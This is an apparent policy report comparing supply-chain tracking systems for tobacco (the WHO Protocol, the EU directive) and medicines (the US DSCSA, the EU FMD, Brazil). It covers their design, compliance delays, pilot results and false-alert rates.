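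In the global seizure data that Gilmore and colleagues reproduce for 2011 and 2012, about 70% of illicit cigarettes were the tobacco companies' own products and only 7% were counterfeits. Most of the rest were "cheap whites", brands that a factory makes legally in one country and sells to traders who smuggle them into another. Seizure data cover only what customs officers catch, which may differ from what smokers buy.

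Drug identifiers help keep fakes out of the legal supply chain, whereas the EU tobacco system, according to the European Commission (2018), monitors legal products so that authorities can find where someone diverted them into the illicit market.

Another difference is that a cigarette company may itself be a suspect. A drug company wants to catch counterfeiters, but a cigarette company is paid when it sells to a distributor, even if the distributor then sells to smugglers. A government therefore can't assume that the company wants the diversion found.

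### What Article 8 requires

Article 8 of the *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2012) sets the tracking rules. The protocol's parent treaty is the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC). Each country that joins the protocol, called a Party, must set up a tracking and tracing system under its own control for all tobacco products made in or imported into its territory. Every pack, and any carton or case around it, must carry a "unique, secure and non-removable" marking, such as a code or a stamp.

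The marking itself has to contain the date and place of manufacture, the factory, a description of the product and, if the manufacturer knows it, the intended market of retail sale. Other information can be in a database that the marking links to:

- the machine that made the pack, and the shift or time;
- the first customer who is not affiliated with the manufacturer, with the invoice, order number and payment records;
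- the intended route, the shipment date, the point of departure, the destination and the consignee;
- any warehousing and shipping;
- the identity of "any known subsequent purchaser".

The intended market is probably the most useful item against diversion. If a pack marked for sale in Ghana turns up in Marseille, it is in the wrong place, even though it is genuine. The rule about the first customer stops a manufacturer from recording only a sale to its own subsidiary.

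The word "known" weakens the list considerably, because firms have to record the information at production, first shipment or import, when a manufacturer knows its first customer but rarely its third. Read strictly, Article 8 requires a good account of the start of the journey and whatever the firm happens to know about the rest. Another paragraph requires the Parties to extend their systems up to the point where firms have discharged all duties and taxes. That limit makes sense for collecting tax, but it does little about people who buy taxed cigarettes in a cheap country and resell them in an expensive one.

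Each Party must have markings on cigarettes, including roll-your-own tobacco, within five years of the Protocol taking effect for it, and on all other tobacco products within ten. The Protocol entered into force on 25 September 2018, so the first Parties' deadlines are September 2023 and September 2028. A country for which it takes effect in 2026 has until 2031 and 2036. In the meantime, a pack from a country that marks its cigarettes can lawfully pass through one that does not yet have to.

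### Asking another country about a seized pack

The officers who seize a smuggled pack are usually in a different country from the records about it. Article 8 therefore creates a "global information-sharing focal point" at the treaty's secretariat to route requests between Parties. Each Party keeps its own data and makes them accessible to the focal point on request, through a secure electronic interface.

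If customs officers in country A find a container of cigarettes whose markings identify a factory in country B, they can send B a query through the focal point. B's authority looks up the codes and replies with the first customer and the intended destination. If that customer was a trader in country C, the officers can then query C. B may not "unreasonably withhold" the information, but it answers in accordance with its national law. A may request the information only if it needs it to detect or investigate illicit trade, and must keep it confidential.

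These conditions protect commercial data, but they also make it slower to discover a crime that nobody has reported. The obvious way to find vanished containers would be to compare all of B's export records with the import records of the countries named as destinations, and look for cargo that never arrived. Article 8 doesn't assign this task to anyone. The word "detect" may allow a Party to try it, but each of the other countries would have to cooperate.

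The focal point has operated since September 2023. GATC's *Tracking and Tracing Systems, including the global information-sharing focal point* (2024), a campaigners' brief for a meeting of the Parties, describes it as an interim platform through which Parties exchange information on request. According to the WHO FCTC decision, that meeting asked the secretariat to add a library of marking patterns. The library should help an officer who finds an unfamiliar stamp work out which country to ask, though the Protocol does not oblige countries outside it to answer.

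### Keeping the industry out

Under Article 8, a Party's obligations may not be "performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry". The authorities may deal with the industry only as far as strictly necessary, but they may make it pay for the tracking system. Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies* records that in 2016 the members of the parent treaty also urged Parties not to consider any proposal or help with tracking from the industry, beyond strictly necessary contacts.

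Gilmore and colleagues trace the ban to evidence that the tobacco companies had taken part in smuggling themselves. An affiliate of RJ Reynolds pleaded guilty in a US smuggling case in 1998, and Canada's major tobacco companies pleaded guilty a decade later. All four of the big transnational firms also reached agreements with the EU.

The ban covers the duties of a Party, but its limits are unclear because firms have duties of their own, some of which nobody else could perform. Only the factory can print a code on each pack as it comes off the line, and only warehouse staff know which lorry they have just loaded. The WHO FCTC text also has Parties require firms to keep records for at least four years and to monitor whether their sales match demand in the intended market. This monitoring rule might have caught many of the old container shipments even without codes, since a large shipment to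 a country where nobody smokes the brand clearly exceeds demand. Each Party has to decide which tasks count as its own. The EU had independent bodies issue the codes and store the data, and left the printing and reporting to the firms.

### How an EU pack gets its code

The EU has built the most complete regional system, under Article 15 of *Directive 2014/40/EU*. The system has applied to cigarettes and roll-your-own tobacco since 20 May 2019. The directive requires more than the Protocol does, mainly after the first sale.

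| Information | Protocol, Article 8 | EU directive, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place of manufacture, factory, product | In the marking | In the code |
| Machine, shift or time of manufacture | In the marking or by link | In the code |
| Intended market | In the marking, if known | In the code |
| Buyers | First unaffiliated customer, and any later ones known | All buyers up to the first shop |
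| Invoices, orders and payments | For the first unaffiliated customer | For all buyers up to the first shop |
| Route | Intended route, with any warehousing and shipping | Intended route, and the actual one as far as the first shop |

European drug manufacturers generate their own serial numbers, but tobacco manufacturers must request theirs from an "ID issuer", which each member state appoints under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2017). The codes normally come from the issuer in the country of manufacture for cigarettes made in the EU, and from the issuer in the country of sale for imports. Questions and answers on the system, published by EUbusiness, describe issuing codes as the task most fundamental to controlling it, because the issuer controls the supply of codes and can make sure that each is unique. A manufacturer that could generate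 its own codes might run an extra shift and mark those packs with a second set.

The manufacturer's request must give details of the planned production, including the factory, the machine, the intended market and the route. Within two working days the issuer generates the codes and sends them first to the database and then to the manufacturer, so the database has a record of each code before the factory can print it. A code has up to 50 characters and contains the issuer's identifier, a serial number that is hard to guess, a product code for the details in the request, and the date and hour of manufacture, which the factory adds. Unused codes stop working after six months, which makes them harder to hoard.

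A scanner then checks that each pack has a readable code. An outside company must install an "anti-tampering device" that records this check as a video or log file the manufacturer can't alter. On a drug carton, the same term means a seal. The manufacturer must keep the recording for nine months and show it to the authorities on request. Since December 2023 the device must also record any failure to mark a pack, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/448* (2023). Fully manual production is exempt from using this equipment.

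### From the factory to the shop door

For example, when a factory in Poland makes a case of 500 packs for the Spanish market, it reports that it has applied the codes and packed the case. It must announce the dispatch within the 24 hours before the lorry leaves. If the driver's firm moves the case to another lorry on the way, it must announce that too. A wholesaler in Zaragoza reports the arrival, and later its own dispatch to a tobacconist. For each sale, the seller also reports the order number, the invoice and the receipt of payment. Firms currently have 24 hours to report events such as arrivals and payments, but from 20 May 2028 the larger ones will have three hours.

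If the case disappears between Poland and Zaragoza, the database contains a dispatch with no matching arrival, which is more than either drug system would show. Someone still has to notice the missing arrival. The regulation lets each member state choose which automatic alerts to set up for events such as abrupt changes in trade, duplicate codes or thefts, and an alert for overdue arrivals would seem to fit.

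The EU system tracks packs only as far as the tobacconist. The shop has to register and give its supplier its identifier codes, but it does not report deliveries, and nobody scans a pack when a smoker buys it. The last entry therefore depends entirely on the wholesaler's report. If a wholesaler sells a case to a smuggler but enters a tobacconist's code, the record looks like an ordinary delivery. An investigator would have to visit the shop and ask what it received to discover the false entry. The Commission reported in 2021 that it and the member states had considerable problems with the quality of the data, including the data on these deliveries to shops. Its 2023 amendment requires the ID issuers to check the addresses that firms and shops supply.

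Cigarettes made in the EU for sale elsewhere also carry codes, and firms report their movements until they leave the EU. But a buyer in West Africa, for example, has no duty under EU law to confirm that the container arrived. The EU's own data therefore stop at about the point where cargo used to vanish in the smuggling that led to these rules, and investigators depend on the destination's records and the focal point. Cigarettes from outside the EU that only cross it on the way to another market need no EU code.

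### Who holds the data

Each manufacturer or importer hires an independent company to run a primary repository, which holds data only on that client's products. A single secondary repository holds a copy of all the data. Wholesalers deal in many manufacturers' brands, so they send their reports to a router, which forwards each one to the right primary repository and copies it to the secondary one. New reports should normally be visible to the authorities within a minute, and the repositories must store the data for at least five years.

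Member states and the Commission can look up where a pack is in the supply chain, what stocks a firm holds, and the flows in and out. The EU's drug database does not allow this. The authorities have full access to the repositories, so they don't have to ask one firm after another, as American drug inspectors do. Since the 2023 amendment, the system must also include an inspection app for their phones. Manufacturers can see the stored data only in justified cases with official permission, and no firm in the trade may change or delete it.

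The ID issuers, the repository companies and the suppliers of anti-tampering devices must all pass the same test of independence from the tobacco industry, which may not control them, even through a minority stake. Their directors must not hold tobacco shares or have worked within tobacco company structures in the past five years. Each company must have earned less than 10% of its worldwide turnover from the tobacco sector over the two years before its appointment. Afterwards the limit rises to 20%, which may allow for the fees from the system, since the tobacco companies pay for it.

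Tobacco manufacturers also choose the company that runs their primary repository and propose the auditor who checks it each year, though the Commission has to approve both. ITSA, a trade association for makers of tax stamps, argues that the EU system is not independent enough to satisfy the Protocol and relies too heavily on accurate reporting by firms. Its members would gain if governments bought more secure stamps, so its claim about independence deserves some skepticism. But it is right about the reliance on accurate reporting. An independent repository protects a wholesaler's report from later tampering but can't ensure that the report was true when filed, and neither could a better stamp on the pack.

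### Factories, leaf and machines outside the records

On 20 May 2024 the EU system expanded to cover all remaining tobacco products, such as cigars, pipe tobacco and heated tobacco. Unmarked stock from before that date could stay on sale until 20 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Extension of EU tobacco traceability system to tobacco products other than cigarettes*. The system still excludes nicotine pouches, which the Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) lists among the products outside the directive.

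A larger gap is that the system can follow only packs that a factory has registered, and the operator of an illegal factory has no reason to ask an ID issuer for codes. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) reports that illicit production has grown and that authorities have found illegal factories in almost all member states. One that Belgian authorities closed in 2025 had four production lines running day and night. The machines could each make about a million cigarettes an hour, which comes to about 200,000 packs of 20 across the four lines.

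The Public Health Agency of Sweden's *The traceability system for tobacco products* explains that shops may not sell packs without a code, so a missing code shows that a pack in a legal shop is illicit. Someone who buys cigarettes out of a car boot is unlikely to look for a code. An illegal factory can copy real codes to make its packs look legal in shops, and since nobody scans packs at the till, a copy may go unnoticed until an inspector visits.

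The auditors found that the directive sets no traceability requirements for the raw tobacco or production machinery that such a factory needs. National customs officials complained to them about the lack of common rules on cigarette paper, filters, flavourings and packaging. In July 2025 the Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco, but not of the other inputs, as part of a new tax directive. The EU had not adopted that directive by May 2026.

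Machines are a partial exception, because ID issuers register those that licensed manufacturers use, and the manufacturers must report when they take one out of service. This helps link a pack to a production line, but it does not track a machine to its next owner. The Protocol's licensing rules are meant to fill that gap. A Party must license or otherwise control anyone who makes, imports or exports cigarette machinery, licence holders must report each machine they acquire or dispose of, and officials must supervise its destruction. The Protocol also requires research into whether other key inputs can be controlled. The EU and 19 of its member states have ratified the Protocol, but the European Court of Auditors found that many member states still had no rules on buying and licensing machinery. Romanian law allowed the authorities to auction seized machines, although there was no effective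 way to monitor what the buyers did with them.

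## Compliance records: how long adoption took and why it slipped

All of these tracking laws took years to produce working records, whereas the Chip Security Act would allow one year. The EU tobacco system was the quickest, with codes on cigarettes five years after the directive. The American drug system will not reach its last pharmacies until November 2027, fourteen years after Congress passed the DSCSA, and that date may be delayed again.

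| System | Adopted | Main duty first applied | Time taken | Last group covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs (DSCSA) | November 2013 | May 2025, manufacturers | 11½ years | November 2027, small pharmacies | 14 years |
| EU drugs (FMD) | June 2011 | February 2019, most countries | 7 years 8 months | 2026, Italy | about 15 years |
| Tobacco treaty (the Protocol) | 2012 | September 2023, cigarettes in the first Parties | about 11 years | No fixed end, as each new Party gets its own deadlines | – |
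| EU tobacco | 2014 | May 2019, cigarettes and rolling tobacco | 5 years | May 2024, other tobacco | 10 years |
| Brazilian drugs | January 2009 | April 2022, planned | 13 years | On hold | – |

The table shows the time until regulators expected firms to perform the main duty, which for the DSCSA is tracing individual packages electronically. Some simpler duties began earlier, such as the lot-level records American sellers had to hand over from 2015.

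### How the American deadline moved

Americans were trying to document the history of drugs long before the DSCSA. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Drug Quality and Security Act becomes law*, a 1987 law mentioned a "pedigree" for drug products, but Congress rewrote the law several times in the 1990s, which stalled the FDA's attempts to regulate. A court ruling then disrupted the policy in 2006. The DSCSA gave the industry ten years' notice of electronic package tracing, which was to start on 27 November 2023.

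In August 2023, three months before that date, the FDA announced that it would not enforce the new requirements for a year, which it called a stabilization period. In June 2024 it exempted small pharmacies until November 2026. On 9 October 2024, seven weeks before the stabilization period ended, it announced a further delay for everyone else. FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1) and Other Requirements of the FD&C Act* (2024) set three new dates: 27 May 2025 for manufacturers and repackagers, 27 August for wholesalers and 27 November for large pharmacies. The deadlines follow the order in which companies pass on the data, since a wholesaler can't pass on serial numbers that the manufacturer never sent.

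The October exemptions applied only to firms that had connected their systems with those of their immediate trading partners by 27 November 2024, or could document that they had tried. The earlier stabilization period had covered every firm, including those that had done nothing. The FDA kept to all three dates, and by the end of 2025 the requirements applied to everyone but the small pharmacies, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*.

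The small pharmacies were supposed to follow in November 2026. On 6 August 2026 the FDA gave them another year.

The FDA counts a pharmacy as small if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. Congress had counted all full-time employees, so a company with 20 pharmacists and technicians and 15 cashiers, all full-time, is small for the FDA but not under the Act. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that the agency's category is broader. The country's 18,900 independent pharmacies have about 12 workers each on average, according to NCPA (2025), the association that represents them, so most of them probably qualify as small.

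The exemption also covers suppliers when they deal with a small pharmacy. A wholesaler that receives a serial number for every carton may therefore omit the numbers when it sells to a small pharmacy. An inspector who finds carton 7K2M9Q on the pharmacy's shelf can still trace it back to the factory, but tracing forward is harder. If the manufacturer recalls that carton because it is dangerous, the wholesaler may know only that it went to one of perhaps 200 small pharmacies that bought cartons from the same lot.

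The older duties still apply to small firms. On 1 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, which had handled products without the required identifier and could not show that it bought only from authorised firms. According to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*, the letter is a sign that the agency is willing to enforce duties the exemption does not cover.

### The assessment of small pharmacies

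Congress expected small pharmacies to struggle. The DSCSA, in FDA's *Title II Drug Quality and Security Act*, required the FDA to hire independent consultants to find out whether pharmacies with 25 or fewer employees could obtain the necessary software and equipment, afford them, and fit them into their work. The consultants had to finish by May 2022, eight and a half years after enactment. That schedule would have left the FDA 18 months before the main deadline to decide whether small firms needed more time or a way to apply for waivers.

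According to the FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) Assessment of Small Dispensers*, the agency first asked for comments on the survey questions in August 2023, when the assessment was already more than a year overdue. The survey opened in August 2026, and small pharmacies had until 22 September to answer it.

NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) reported in October that over 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers had responded to FDA's survey. That is a low response, given that FDA's *Small Dispensers Assessment under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) described plans to email 18,430 companies and projected 922 completed questionnaires. The agency had originally expected 200, but raised the figure after trade associations objected that so few answers could not show what tracing costs small pharmacies.

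The FDA says it wants to understand pharmacies' experiences and will not calculate margins of error. A few hundred answers may be enough to learn what goes wrong when a small pharmacy installs tracing software. But Congress also asked whether the cost is prohibitive, and volunteers who make up about 3% of the mailing list can't show how many pharmacies are unable to pay. Pharmacies too short-staffed to install the software may also lack the time for a two-hour questionnaire, but the angriest owners may have been the keenest to reply, so it is hard to guess which way the answers are biased.

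There was no sign of a published assessment by 5 December 2026, so the number of replies is the only result so far. The FDA's plan gave the contractor three weeks after the survey closed, until mid-October, to deliver the assessment. The Act gives the agency 30 days from receipt to publish it and 180 days to hold a public meeting. If the contractor was on time, the FDA must hold the meeting by about April 2027, seven months before the exemption ends.

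Another extension seems quite likely. If the FDA decides to set special terms for small pharmacies by regulation, the Act requires it to publish the final regulation at least two years before the terms take effect. A regulation published now could not take effect until a year after November 2027.

### Europe started on time, with an exception for alerts

The European drug system did start on the planned date, 9 February 2019, three years after the EU published the detailed rules in February 2016. At first, though, scans of genuine medicines often set off alerts, for example because a manufacturer had uploaded the wrong data. The body that runs the European hub therefore promoted its own "stabilisation period", in which pharmacists could dispense a pack despite an alert after checking the packaging carefully.

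The period was supposed to be temporary. According to the European Commission, it was extended several times, and in March 2024, five years after the start, six member states still allowed pharmacists to dispense packs that had raised alerts. In those countries, the second carton with a copied code would have raised an alert as designed, but the patient might still have taken the tablets home.

Adoption looks better when measured by connections to the system. The number of unconnected European pharmacies fell from 3,967 at the end of 2022 to six by March 2024. Hospitals and other healthcare institutions lagged, with 760 of about 7,200 still unconnected. The Commission attributes the low hospital figures to a limited number of countries.

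But pharmacists who are connected to the system do not always scan packs. In September 2023, 26% of the packs that should have had a final scan, which decommissions them, left the pharmacy or hospital without one. Some pharmacists admitted skipping it because the alerts held up their work and annoyed patients. By December 2025 the share of packs decommissioned had risen to 90%, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation by the organisation that runs the hub. At 10 billion packs a year, roughly a billion still never get the one scan on which the European design depends.

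Greece and Italy came late for a different reason. Both already had national systems, so the EU gave them until February 2025 to switch. Queirós dates Greece's entry to 2025 and Italy's to 2026. Belgium had the same option but started with everyone else in 2019. According to Digital Law Asia, a site sponsored by a Taiwanese law school, Italy had passed a law in 2002 that put a numbered sticker on each pack and sent the movements of packs to a central database. A country with an older system has to replace working equipment and gains less from doing so, which may be why two of the EU's early starters were the last to join.

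### The tobacco treaty after the first deadline

The first countries to join the Protocol had to mark their cigarettes by September 2023. Two years later, only 46 of the 69 Parties required to report their progress had done so. In the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025), 70% of those 46 reported marking cigarette packs, and 91% of the ones that did gave each pack a unique identifier.

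Those percentages correspond to 32 Parties that reported markings and 29 that reported unit-level identifiers, which can be used to track a single pack. The 29 make up 42% of the 69 Parties. The true share could be higher because some of the 23 Parties that reported nothing about markings may have a system, although a government with a working system has little reason not to report it. Some of the 14 Parties that reported having no markings may have joined too recently for their deadline to have passed.

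The EU and its member states sent 14 of the 46 reports. EU law has required unit codes on cigarettes since 2019, so these 14 are presumably all among the 32 Parties that mark their packs. If so, only 18 of the 32 reporting Parties outside the EU mark theirs, and the treaty's record there is weaker than the overall figure of 32 out of 46.

The rates are even lower for exports, which matter most for diversion. Of the Parties that mark cigarettes, 56% (18 countries) mark packs intended for export, though some of the others may have no exports to mark. Only 41% of reporting Parties require firms to check that their sales match demand in the intended market.

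Several of the largest cigarette producers, including China, Indonesia and the United States, had not joined the Protocol by then. The Protocol requires markings on packs that legally enter a Party's territory, but a pack made in one of these countries and smuggled to a Party without ever legally entering any Party's territory may have no code that customs officers there can look up.

The secretariat changed most of the questions for 2025, so the answers cannot be compared with earlier ones to show how fast the Parties are moving. Serbia has introduced a full tracking system and Gambia has introduced tax stamps, while India was still proposing the legislation it needs.

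### Brazil puts its system on hold

Brazil passed a law in January 2009 to track medicines electronically, and its regulator, ANVISA, issued detailed rules in 2017. By April 2022, every prescription medicine was supposed to have a serial number, and every firm in the supply chain was supposed to report what happened to its packs.

Serialization was due to begin in Brazil in April 2022, after thirteen years of preparation. On 12 April the Senate approved a bill that was mainly about replacing paper leaflets with a QR code. According to Digital Law Asia, the bill also removed the requirement to serialize each pack and ANVISA's duty to build the national system. The site lists the system as on hold.

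A Brazilian manufacturer that had prepared on time had paid for printers, cameras and software that the law no longer required. A competitor that had ignored the deadline had saved the money. (Some of the equipment would have been useful anyway to firms that export to Europe or the United States.)

### Why the dates slipped

American regulators most often blame delays on small firms at the end of the chain. In an industry-run survey in 2021, eight years after the DSCSA became law, half of manufacturers and distributors said they were exchanging electronic tracing data with each other, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*. Distributors and pharmacies were not exchanging any. NCPA says that connecting to a software provider remains a significant expense and that insurers have not raised dispensing fees to cover it. NCPA represents those who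 would have to pay, but its complaint is plausible because a pharmacy with 12 workers can't spread the cost over hundreds of branches.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because Europe also has many small pharmacies and connected all but six of them within about five years of starting. The design of the two systems probably matters more. A European pharmacy needs a connection to one national repository, while an American one has to collect data from every supplier it uses. PDG (2025), an industry body that works with the FDA on the new systems, reported that American pharmacies at a public meeting in September 2025 complained about the growing number of supplier websites they had to visit to collect their records. In Europe, hospitals have lagged even though they are not small, because they handle so many packs that scanning each one is a burden. In 2018, an expert group proposed a single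 code for many packs as a remedy.

The EU tobacco system requires even less of the last firm in the chain. Tobacconists do not report deliveries, so the system could start in 2019 without waiting for hundreds of thousands of shopkeepers to buy scanners.

Pharmacies also depend on other firms' data. A pharmacy is not allowed to accept a carton without its records, so it can spend money and train its staff but still be unable to comply because a supplier sent an incomplete file. In a June 2025 PDG survey, 39% of pharmacies said they received complete serialized data from at least 80% of their suppliers. In September the figure was 70%. The wholesalers' deadline passed between the two surveys, which suggests that a firm deadline upstream helps firms downstream. But the samples were small, with 30 pharmacies in June and 73 in September, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of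 the rise.

Even 80% is far too low. If a pharmacy receives 500 packages a day and has complete data for 95% of them, its staff must set aside 25 packages a day and ask about them. Only a minority of the pharmacies in PDG's survey had reached 95%. Large pharmacies told the meeting that they needed close to 100%.

Contracts often don't say who has to answer the questions. Hogan Lovells, which advises drug companies, reports that many agreements between pharmacies and their suppliers did not specify how the data would arrive, how to handle errors or whom to call. Wholesalers told the PDG meeting that they could not help when the fault lay between a pharmacy and its software company. In Europe, private companies run the repositories' software under service contracts that do not guarantee quick changes, and the Commission blames these arrangements for delays in developing and introducing the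 tools. It adds that the trade groups on the governing boards sometimes disagreed so much that they could not make strategic decisions.

These problems mattered more because the product was medicine, and a missing file can keep a genuine drug off the shelf. Some participants in the PDG meeting reported delays that affected up to tens of thousands of prescriptions. They were particularly worried about expensive drugs that manufacturers ship directly to hospitals and clinics while the paperwork goes through a wholesaler, because a missing file can postpone a cancer patient's treatment. These participants wanted flexibility from the FDA, and PDG took no position on their accounts. Still, the FDA had given the same reason in October 2024, when it wrote that some firms could not correct bad data without significantly delaying deliveries, including deliveries of drugs already in shortage.

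The tobacco treaty's delays must have causes other than fear of shortages, since governments don't need to protect the supply of cigarettes. Mauritius, Nigeria and Togo told the secretariat that they lacked money, equipment or technical capacity. Burkina Faso, India and Norway reported gaps in their laws or late legislation. Ecuador, Gabon and Kenya named interference by the tobacco industry as a significant barrier. Governments explaining their own lateness have a reason to blame the industry, but its history with smuggling makes the accusation plausible. A government that is short of money is also more likely to accept a tracking system that the industry offers to supply.

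### Whether the extensions rewarded waiting

When the FDA first exempted small pharmacies in 2024, it wrote that they should not use the exemption to justify delay. But a small pharmacy that bought tracing software in time for the November 2023 deadline will have paid for it for four years before the law requires it. Each extension also came less than six months before the deadline it replaced, after diligent firms had already spent the money. After two or three extensions, it makes sense for a business on thin margins to wait for the next one.

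The regulators still had a strong case for not enforcing the rules on the first day. Strict enforcement would have blocked some genuine medicines to stop a presumably much smaller number of fakes. All the national authorities that answered the Commission's survey thought their legal supply chains had been safe before the EU rules. If they were right, a year's delay let few fakes through, whereas refusing every pack with a data error would have hurt patients immediately. But they may have been wrong, because they had not consistently counted falsified medicines before the rules.

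The case is weaker for the latest American extension. The FDA granted it mainly to hold the public meeting and finish the assessment, which Congress had wanted by May 2022. Small pharmacies are getting the extra year largely because the agency is late, whether or not they need it.

The extensions of October 2024 seem to have worked better. Firms had to show that they had started, suppliers had to be ready before their customers, and the FDA then kept to the dates. Pharmacies reported much more complete data within a month of the wholesalers' deadline. But small pharmacies are exempt until November 2027, and they do not have to show any progress or even tell the FDA that they are using the exemption.

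## Pilots and operating statistics: errors, false alarms and incomplete trails in the drug systems

Even when every firm is connected to a tracking system, their records can be wrong. The FDA had early warning of this from 20 pilot projects that ran between May 2019 and June 2020. The European system has produced almost seven years of figures on how often a scan triggers an alert.

### What the American pilots tried

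The DSCSA requires the FDA to run at least one pilot. According to the FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Pilot Project Program* (2023), the agency received 38 proposals and chose 20, covering large and small firms at every stage of the supply chain. Participants paid for their own projects and wrote their own conclusions, which FDA staff checked only for gross errors about the law. Technology vendors led about half of the projects, so the results are probably more reliable about failures than successes.

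The basic exchange of records worked. The wholesaler AmerisourceBergen traded with nine manufacturers, a pharmacy chain and a hospital, using three different software systems, and compared the electronic records with the goods that staff scanned at each end. Other teams tested the verification router, a shared service that wholesalers use to check returned drugs. When a wholesaler scans a returned carton, the router looks up the product code in a directory and forwards the query to the computer that holds the manufacturer's serial numbers. Sanofi's team showed that this computer can belong to a contractor. The company that marketed the drug answered the queries first, and then the team changed the directory entry to send them to the factory that had packed it.

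The router was less dependable as a network. The software company rfxcel tried to test whether it was ready, but found that many of the systems it wanted to query lacked complete connections. Several providers then moved to new test environments to prepare for a November 2019 deadline, which broke working connections. Testing had to continue into 2020, when the team tried 16 kinds of request and reply with 11 responding systems.

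At least seven projects used or planned to use a blockchain. In a blockchain, many firms hold copies of a shared ledger, and no single firm can change its past entries. MediLedger, a group of 23 organisations that included Pfizer, McKesson and Walmart, gave each carton a digital token. Only the manufacturer could create the token, and only one firm could own it at a time. To sell carton 7K2M9Q, wholesaler A would offer the token to wholesaler B, and the transfer would take effect when B accepted. If A then tried to sell the same carton to C, the software would block the second transfer. Because competitors would share the ledger, the design also used zero-knowledge proofs, which let a firm prove mathematically that a transfer is valid without revealing its business data.

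This pilot is the closest of the drug pilots to the proposed chip registry because it records one current owner for each item. It would stop a dishonest seller from using one genuine record to cover two sales. But the seller could still sell the carton for cash and keep the token, and the ledger would still list the seller as the owner.

Another team, The Optimal Solution, started with a blockchain but dropped it after estimating its storage needs. The team concluded that the ledger would cost more than expected once every sale record had to list individual packages, so it redesigned the system around existing technology. The FDA endorsed neither approach. It noted that some pilots exchanged data through one central system and others through many linked ones, and it put more weight on getting firms to define and organise their data the same way.

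### Cartons that do not match their records

The wholesaler Cardinal Health ran the most useful pilot on errors, which examined its data exchanges with 150 other companies. One of the two kinds of problem it found was a faulty file, which had the wrong format, listed events in an impossible order or left out a field. One such fault can make the whole file fail, so a missing date can hold up every carton in a shipment. Most of the trading partners could not correct these errors after they had sent the goods and the data.

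In the second, the file was readable but did not match the goods. Suppose a quality inspector takes one carton out of a sealed case of 48 for testing and replaces it with another, and nobody updates the list. The wholesaler scans the code on the case and infers the 48 serial numbers from the old list. When the wholesaler splits the case, a pharmacy receives a genuine carton without a record, and a record for the carton that is still in the inspector's laboratory.

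Under the DSCSA, the pharmacy cannot accept that carton. A fake could also appear on the pharmacy's computer as a product with no matching record. Cardinal's team therefore wanted a way to separate routine errors between established partners from truly suspect products. This makes sense, but it also lets a dishonest partner pass off a planted carton as a packing mistake.

Small firms had the same problems and less help with them. The software company Providence Health Technologies worked with 17 small pharmacies, including some that serve hospitals and long-term care, to compare their suppliers' records with the barcodes on the packages. Some records didn't match the barcodes, and some barcodes were missing, unreadable or incomplete. PriMed, a wholesaler with about 20 employees, reported that connecting to the verification router strained its staff and finances.

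The best recent American figures, from PDG's 2025 pharmacy surveys, measure missing records, not wrong ones. PDG's members include drug companies, wholesalers, pharmacy chains and tracing software vendors, so they have an interest in how patient the FDA is. The answers also depend on what each pharmacy counts as complete. A pharmacy may receive a serial number for every carton on an invoice and never compare those numbers with the boxes. The rate of mismatches in the United States could therefore be considerably higher or lower than the surveys suggest.

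### European alerts since 2019

Europe has better figures because each failed scan leaves an alert in a shared system. When the system started, about 6% of scans set off an alert, according to GMP Publishing's *FMD alerts in 2020*. By July 2019, about 3% of scans led to false alerts, according to ECA Academy's *Track & Trace*. At that point, two-fifths of manufacturers and a quarter of pharmacies, hospitals, wholesalers and other users had yet to connect, as Brennan (2019) reported in *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System*.

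The rate has since fallen a long way. The European average was 0.17% in 2023, according to *FMD in Ireland* by Mac Namee, operations manager of the Irish body that runs the national system. Queirós gives 0.08% for December 2025, one seventy-fifth of the starting rate. That is still above the target of less than 0.05% that the members of the European hub organisation agreed on.

Alert rates vary widely between countries. In March 2024 the rate in seven countries ranged from 0.16% to 1.17%, with Liechtenstein the highest, according to the European Commission. Finland's rate in 2025 was about 0.01%, according to a newsletter from Fimvo (2026), the country's verification body. Liechtenstein is so small that a few badly configured scanners could explain its figure. But Finland uses the same barcode under the same EU regulation as countries with many times its alert rate, so much of the difference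 probably comes from training, software and how quickly people correct errors.

Pharmacists do not seem to have stopped scanning the packs that give them trouble, which would also lower the alert rate. The share of packs that miss their final scan fell from 26% in September 2023 to 10% in December 2025. German pharmacies and other users made about 50 million transactions a week in 2025, up from 39 million in 2021, according to *securPharm* (2026), a yearbook entry on the system by ABDA, the German pharmacists' association.

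Catching a copied code takes two scans, so the rise in scanning increases the chance of detection more than proportionally. If a counterfeiter copies the code of one genuine carton onto one fake, the alert comes only if a pharmacist decommissions the first of the two cartons and someone then scans the second. If each carton has a 74% chance of getting its final scan, the chance that both do is 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 81%. These figures assume that pharmacists skip scans at random. A counterfeiter who knows of a pharmacy that never scans can sell there without risking an alert at the counter.

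### Why genuine packs set off alerts

The European Commission lists three main causes of the high alert rates: mistakes in the data that companies upload, scanner problems and double decommissioning.

One upload mistake can trigger many alerts. If a manufacturer ships a batch of 10,000 cartons without uploading the serial numbers, every carton will fail verification, but each pharmacy may see only one or two of the failures. Once someone recognizes that the alerts are related, one correct upload clears the rest of the batch. According to ECA Academy's *Safety Features*, manufacturers can avoid much of this by scanning sample packs before releasing a batch and waiting for confirmation that the national system has received the data.

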